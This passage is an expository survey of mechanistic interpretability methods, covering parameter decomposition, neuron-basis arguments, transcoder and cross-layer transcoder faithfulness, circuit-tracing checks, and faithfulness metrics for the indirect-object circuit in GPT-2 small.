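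The first version of the method had three loss terms, for faithfulness to the weights, a minimal number of active components, and simplicity. It estimated importance from gradients, and every component took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the smaller components, the learned importances and the random masks. Both versions recovered the known mechanisms of the toy networks they were tested on. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) added a version of the reconstruction loss that sets each mask to exactly g_c, which helps training converge. VPD leaves this loss out. Its developers found that a decomposition trained on it can score almost perfectly without capturing any more of the original computation.

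VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Enlarging the dictionary didn't increase the number of components in use, which is good evidence against the splitting that affects transcoders. The results on consistency between seeds are less reassuring. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues matched each component to its nearest counterpart in a run with another seed, and found that the average similarity was about the same as for transcoders trained on the same kind of objective, or slightly better.

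The reconstruction is also far from exact. With every component at full strength, the model performs like the original after 82% of its training. With only the components that VPD marks as needed, it performs like the original after 8 to 12%, depending on the cut-off for "needed". This result comes from replacing the whole model at once, whereas the 10% for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer, but it still leaves much of the model's performance unexplained.

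The more serious weakness appears when an adversary chooses which components to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some of the supposedly unneeded components destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because each unused component adds a little noise and an adversary can choose to remove just those whose noise happens to cancel the rest. This is reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until someone does, it seems that components can be called unneeded only under the removals that have been tried.

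Two later methods use less compute by attempting less. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the components that process a chosen set of texts. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tie each weight component to one activation feature and train the components to reproduce their own matrix's output instead of the whole model's. This let them decompose single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. To evaluate the components, they showed a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For components from Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was 0.62 with their method and 0.20 with VPD, the same as guessing, although VPD's developers had never tuned it for a model of that size.

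But Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the components sum to the weights and survive arbitrary removals, after finding that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements were the main reason to trust parameter decomposition over a transcoder. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method.

### Networks built to be easier to divide

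Researchers can also train a network that is easier to divide. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the network separately for each of a set of simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Pruning removed the neurons, attention channels and residual stream channels that the task didn't need, by fixing them at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from pruning ordinary transformers with similar overall performance.

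Small circuits with few connections are much easier to check by hand. But a weight-sparse network is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size, and explaining it doesn't explain the model people use. Bilinear networks, which replace the usual nonlinearity with a product of two weighted sums, have similar drawbacks, but researchers can analyse their weights directly.

### The case for returning to neurons

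In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. One reason was that earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the entries of an MLP block's output as its neurons. The block computes that output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activations before this multiplication. The block's nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, so each is more likely to mean something on its own.

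One test of this used subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Each circuit kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and set the rest to their averages. The score was how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, making the circuit roughly as compact as one built from SAE features.

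Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much broader claim. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now rejects its best-known evidence for superposition, the InceptionV1 circuit in which "car" is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. He argues that if the network stored "car" there, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, and he finds that none does. He also trained a version of InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

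Cammarata gives rough estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, based on preliminary audits. A modern neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can do different things, so he counts each sign separately as a "pole". About 90% of poles mainly do one thing, sometimes with minor variations. Another 7% do two connected things, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

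Some of that difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some comes from how a job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if we count only strong activations, but if we count weak ones too, it has one broad job or several narrow ones, depending on how loosely we define the term. The 90% is therefore best read as an informed impression. Cammarata says that the precise number depends on where one sets the thresholds. He also thinks that a single score doesn't matter much, and included one mainly because early readers wanted it.

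In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped its firings by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

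They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and scored the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token from the description. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
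- A model wrote new text from the description, and some of this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description can get a high first score too easily, because it only has to distinguish the neuron's passages from random text. A vague description such as "ships" would distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random passages, but not from passages about other ships. The simulation score is more informative, since it measures whether the description is good enough to reproduce the neuron's activations. But it covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

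Cammarata and Tigges both work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work and so benefits if models prove easy to interpret. But most of VPD's main developers also work there, so the company has researchers on both sides of the question.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Fellows Program, November 2026) provides some of the support. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. Judged by what they add, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute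 one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another without ever contributing both at once.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

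The most specific objection concerns how many neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. Within each family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

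They also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but left untouched a further expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. They report that ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%, so the neurons are still sparse, but less so than they appear from the original figure.

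Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they preserved one preference between two verb forms, whereas inneratom-ai preserved the model's predictions in general. Even when a neuron is easy to describe, the full computation on a token can be too large to follow.

Another objection is about the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to think that neurons would fail such tests, but a description that works on ordinary text might well fail on a jailbreak. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*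 finds that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, give less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This weakens claims about neural networks in general more than claims about recent language models.

### Comparing the choices

Neurons now seem the best place to start for a claim about one behaviour in a language model, because using them doesn't require verifying the accuracy of a substitute first. Learned parts are worth training when the explanation in terms of neurons is too long to read, or when a mechanism is spread over many neurons or heads. The amount of training varies a lot. In the comparison by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, each transcoder trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD trained on about 13 billion.

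| Parts | Completeness | Cost | Ease of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons and attention heads | Nearly everything in the layers, though one mechanism may spread over many parts | Free to obtain, but someone has to describe them | Easy: ablate the part in the original network |
| SAE features | The activations at one point, minus an error | Training for each layer and each model | Easy to measure the error, hard to show that the features are the network's own |
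| Transcoders | The MLP blocks, minus an error, without attention | Similar to SAEs | Easy to compare outputs with the original block, harder to compare inner steps |
| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Attention and MLP weights, with a small remainder | High; the language model that VPD decomposed has 67 million parameters | Easy to check that the components sum to the weights, hard to check that the "unneeded" ones are removable in every combination |
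| Weight-sparse transformers | The whole of a specially trained network | A new network, with lower capability for its size | Easy within that network, but the results may not apply to an ordinary one |

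## Checking a trained substitute against the original network

A circuit that a researcher reads from transcoders explains the original network only if both compute their outputs in the same way. Training rewards any mechanism that approximates the MLP block's output with few active features, even if the block uses a different mechanism.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits that he underappreciated how big a change moving from SAEs to transcoders was. An SAE with clear features may make the computation hard to follow but won't misrepresent it, whereas a transcoder can misrepresent it and may then behave differently from the layer on unfamiliar text. The transcoder has to match the network's activations after every layer, which limits how much its computation can differ, just as two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably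 be the same program.

### A feature for a data point that the network never memorised

In Olah's toy model, the original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number as in the split network. Each input number is either 0 or, with a set probability, a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same neurons as the original.

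Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder grew an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). This equals 1 on p, so the feature alone produces the correct output, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). It equals 0 on an input with a single 1. The original network has no such feature, since it handles each number separately.

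The extra feature forms because it makes the transcoder sparser. The ordinary solution needs three active features on p, and the solution with the extra feature needs only one. Olah found that such features require both a repeated data point and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determines whether they form. When p made up 5% of the data, the ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed off on p.

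Real networks probably memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for them. Such a feature therefore indicates a problem only if a comparison shows that it doesn't match the original network.

Comparing outputs on p doesn't help, because they agree. But suppose we lower the first number in p from 1 to 0.9. The original's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). If only the extra feature is active, the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians to the training loss:

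$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Calculating it in full takes a lot of computation, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives an estimate with much less. Reordering or rescaling the neurons of a ReLU layer doesn't change its Jacobian, so comparing Jacobians also avoids the problem with comparing raw weights.

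The penalty removed the extra feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah sees two problems with the penalty. A transcoder could match the derivatives artificially, using features with large weights that are barely active, which some sparsity penalties penalize only slightly. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal if the network uses superposition. When a feature is spread over 10 neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains traces of them, which a good transcoder should leave out. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The note shows that this failure can happen, but has no data on how often it does in language models.

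### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

In early 2026, researchers argued that cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to unfaithfulness. The transcoders' features can write directly to later layers, so an early feature can supply the result of a later step without that step taking place.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

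$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons output 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The original network needs both layers, since cutting the connection between them destroys the answer, but the transcoder makes it look as if the network gets from a, b, c and d to the answer in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both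 steps.

The training loss favours the shortcut. The sparsity penalty in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, which the group followed, is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,\|w_i\|\,a_i)$$

where a_i is a feature's activity and w_i joins its output weights for all layers into one long vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. Because tanh levels off, the saving can be larger still. Some cross-layer transcoders have no such penalty and just keep the most active features, and there the additional writing is free.

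The group's preferred fix was to add up the lengths layer by layer, so that writing to four layers gives a penalty of 4, but they hadn't tried it. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers, so this detail of the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

Evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders with a matched setup had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder drew nearly all their contributions from the first two layers, while circuits from per-layer transcoders drew on all layers about equally. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different developers trained the two kinds.

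The choice of trained substitute can change the conclusion. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "sublicense, and/or". In per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to this prediction. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. They concede that this circuit could be the correct one, since nobody knows the true circuit.

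Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the trade-off. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the model itself has such a chain, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

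### How circuit tracing checks its replacement model

Circuit tracing replaces all of a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, then graphs the features that led to a particular output on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. With every block replaced, the 18-layer model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

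Since 50% is too low for studying individual prompts, they build a "local replacement model" for each one. They add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original network's activations and output exactly.

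Error terms guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's, so the match is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose we replace a network that computes the absolute value of x with the rule "output x". On an input of −3, the rule gives −3 instead of 3, so we add an error term of 6. If we then change the input to −2 and keep the error term, the original's output falls from 3 to 2, while the substitute's rises from 3 to 4.

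Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features instead of error terms. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error term. The replacement score counts only the influence that can be traced back to the tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score also gives partial credit to paths that start at an error term but pass through features. It averages the share of each node's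 input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

For a representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. These scores help identify prompts that the method handles badly, such as a scrambled request for malware where nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. But the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score doesn't show that it is more faithful, because a shortcut that skips steps also leaves fewer places for errors to enter.

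Perturbation experiments are better evidence because they change the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between each feature's effect on later features and the influence that the graph had predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

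Some of the successful perturbations were almost certain to succeed. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on the next is a fixed calculation from their weights. If the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word, then inhibiting A will inhibit B automatically, so theEXPERIMENT is informative only if it checks whether C and the word respond too. In the case studies, the experimenters also tended to pick the layer range with the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output. The experiments support the main paths in those graphs, but they are too coarse to confirm individual connections.

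### Substitutes for mechanisms that are already known

Researchers can also check a substitute by training it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

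Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token, and matched 59% of the original's tokens. It recovered some recognisable greater-than features without the manual experiments that Hanna's group needed. But the most influential feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was exactly 11, which looks more like a lookup than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

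This is a partial success at best. It isn't a clear failure either, because Goodfire selected features using one prompt, whereas Hanna's group combined results from many. Goodfire also measured each feature in isolation, using a technique designed for ordinary transformers.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a more exact test, using a network whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors better than SAEs did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. But this is an easy case for a transcoder because the layer it imitates already has the form of a sparse sum.

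### A procedure for checking a substitute

Start by inserting the substitute and measuring the model's loss. Many papers report this as "loss recovered":

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. A reply to Bushnaq's comment on SAE errors gives plausible losses of 13 for the ablated model, 3 with the SAE and 2 for the original, which makes the score 10/11, or about 91%. Yet a rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct token falls from about 14% to 5%. The score is high because the ablated model's loss is so high. If a gentler ablation gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 67%.

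Reporting all three losses is better, along with the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss where possible. Converting loss to compute requires a good scaling curve, which is often hard to find. Even then, a small rise in loss can hide a lot of damage, because a large model might predict most common tokens well with only a fraction of its circuits.

Papers still rely on comparing outputs, although the lookup table for the XOR network would pass such a test perfectly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that poor transcoders were not the reason a circuit was missing. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in an image generator and judged the transcoders "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis" because the images looked much the same.

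Loss should also be measured with one layer replaced at a time and with all of them replaced, since transcoders trained together can compensate for one another's errors. The "bridging loss" in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) could help detect this. It feeds activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and compares the predictions. If a transcoder's output works only with the transcoders after it, the original layers should produce poor predictions from it.

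The second step is to compare derivatives. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block in Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of this similarity came from features that closely copied individual neurons. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, while the rest alone scored about 0.05. The neuron copies were also more stable across training seeds. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained with different seeds, shared only about 22,000 features, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately).

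These results are a serious problem for circuits built from the other features, but they don't make those features useless. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", some transcoder features combined two to four neurons with mixed meanings into a cleaner "red" feature. Superposition could also lower the similarity score of a faithful transcoder, and nobody has established what a good score would be. A high score can be misleading too, because derivatives describe only small changes around the inputs tested. For example, the functions x and |x| have the same derivative at every positive number but differ at negative ones.

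The next check is to perturb both systems in the same way, keeping any error terms fixed, and compare the direction and size of the changes at every later layer. The experimenter should choose the layers and perturbation strengths before looking at the results. Random perturbations are easy to generate but may fall in directions the network hardly uses. Changes to earlier features are probably more realistic. If attention stays frozen in both systems, the test will miss any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

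A final check is to test the substitute on inputs unlike those used to train it. A commenter asked for this test on the XOR network, suggesting inputs other than 1 and −1. A one-step shortcut written by hand illustrates what the test might reveal. The shortcut has four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs, and their sum equals i on all 16 original inputs. But if a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while all four features give 0.

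A failure on strange inputs doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ on ordinary ones, since the substitute may just be inaccurate where it had no training data. Success doesn't prove that the mechanisms match, either. One of the researchers welcomed the suggestion but replied that two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so no input would produce different answers. The commenter was content with that, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to predict outputs, but the intermediate steps also matter to someone who plans to edit the model or ablate part of it.

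## Testing whether a circuit produces the behaviour

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating parts of the original network and measuring how well the rest performs. A circuit is sufficient if the network can still do the task after they ablate everything outside the circuit. It is necessary if the network can't do the task after they ablate the circuit. They also check whether the circuit leaves out parts it should include (completeness) and whether it includes parts it doesn't need (minimality).

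*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied most of these tests to a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Other researchers have since studied this circuit heavily, so its weaknesses are unusually well known.

### The task and the score

In the indirect object identification task, each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and then names one of them again in an unfinished clause like "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the indirect object, which is "Mary" in this example. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

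A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The model's score on a prompt is its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

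This score ignores every token except the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. A circuit that scores well may therefore explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" without explaining why it predicts a name at all.

### Finding candidate parts

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched one head's activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names into a run on the original sentence, and let the change reach the output directly but not through other heads. They call this path patching. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 turned out to raise the right name's logit directly. They then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back to the input. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

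| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
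| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the name movers' job when someone ablates the name movers |

They also tested some of these roles separately. For example, when they passed names through the name movers' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

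The circuit contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in all their main experiments. When they ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the heads do when the MLP blocks are intact.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Let F(C) be the average score when we ablate everything outside circuit C. F(M) is the score of the whole model, F(M∖C) is the score when we ablate only the circuit, and F(∅) is the score when we ablate every candidate part. Then

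$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Both quantities equal 1 for an ideal circuit. Most papers call the first faithfulness, and this section uses the word in that sense. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second "kill".

Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure of faithfulness, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|. For their circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. The normalised score can differ from this percentage. For example, it would be 94% for the same circuit if ablating everything moved the score to −3.56.

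A large drop in task performance after ablating a circuit may only mean that the circuit contains general-purpose parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended task. In Qwen3-1.7B, one common way of ranking attention heads matched the best methods on necessity (how much ablation hurts the intended task) for four of five tasks. But for three of the five, ablating its top-ranked heads damaged the other tasks more than the intended one.

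### Completeness and minimality

A network might have two heads, P and B, whose outputs add up to the score. P normally outputs 3. B outputs 3 minus P's output, so B normally outputs 0. Ablation sets a head's output to zero.

The circuit {P} is sufficient, because the score is still 3 when we ablate B. But it isn't necessary, because when we ablate P, B outputs 3 instead and the score stays at 3. We would not find B if we tested only sufficiency.

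Wang and colleagues' completeness test is designed to catch such cases. It compares the circuit with the whole model after removing the same parts K from both:

$$\text{Incompleteness} = \max_{K \subseteq C} \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

Removing P from the circuit {P} leaves a score of 0, while removing P from the model leaves a score of 3, so the circuit's incompleteness is 3. The circuit {P, B} is complete.

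Minimality needs the same care. Removing B from {P, B} changes nothing, so B looks redundant. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part v as needed if removing it matters after the removal of some other set K:

$$\text{Minimality}(v) = \max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} \left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

If K is {P}, removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0, so B is needed.

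Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found eight other heads that compensated, and added these backup heads to the circuit.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test each one as K. The incompleteness was small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But choosing heads one at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible raised it to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full score. The circuit is therefore missing something important, and the heads in the sets chosen this way followed no obvious pattern. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's total for some K.

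A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, so it scored better on faithfulness than the published circuit. Removing whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a successful prediction about the unmodified model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

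### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated activation with its average over sentences that had three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as their grammar. Other researchers make other choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

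- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes (whole parts), edges (connections between two parts) or entire paths
- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same choices.

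These choices greatly affect the indirect object circuit's score. Cutting edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another prompt ("resampling") gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for edges the difference could have been due to chance. Ablating at every token lowered the scores further. The circuit's published description specifies edges and token positions, so the closest test of it cuts edges at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

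*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most studies still keep all the outgoing connections of the parts they select. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because its parts may rely on connections that nobody identified.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. We can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

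$$\frac{(3 + 1)/2}{(4 + 0.5)/2} \approx 89\%, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.5}\right) \approx 138\%$$

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt first, then averaging, gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. A few prompts where the model barely prefers either name can dominate that average because the divisor is close to zero, and some individual scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Researchers still divide first. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does so and then picks the smallest circuit that scores at least 85%.

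Averages also hide how much the score varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A good explanation should match the model in both ways, since otherwise the researcher may have picked parts whose errors happen to cancel on average.

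Some of these disagreements have no correct answer. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the true mechanism is known. One Tracr model calculates what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information in place, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

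A high faithfulness score therefore supports only the claim that these parts are enough to reach that score on the inputs tested, under the ablation used. The score may not carry over to another kind of input, even if only the inputs change. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatically discovered circuit for indirect objects scored 0.07 on sentences with two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three, though it was a poor circuit to begin with. Passing the test also doesn't rule out that other circuits would pass.

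### What benchmarks standardise

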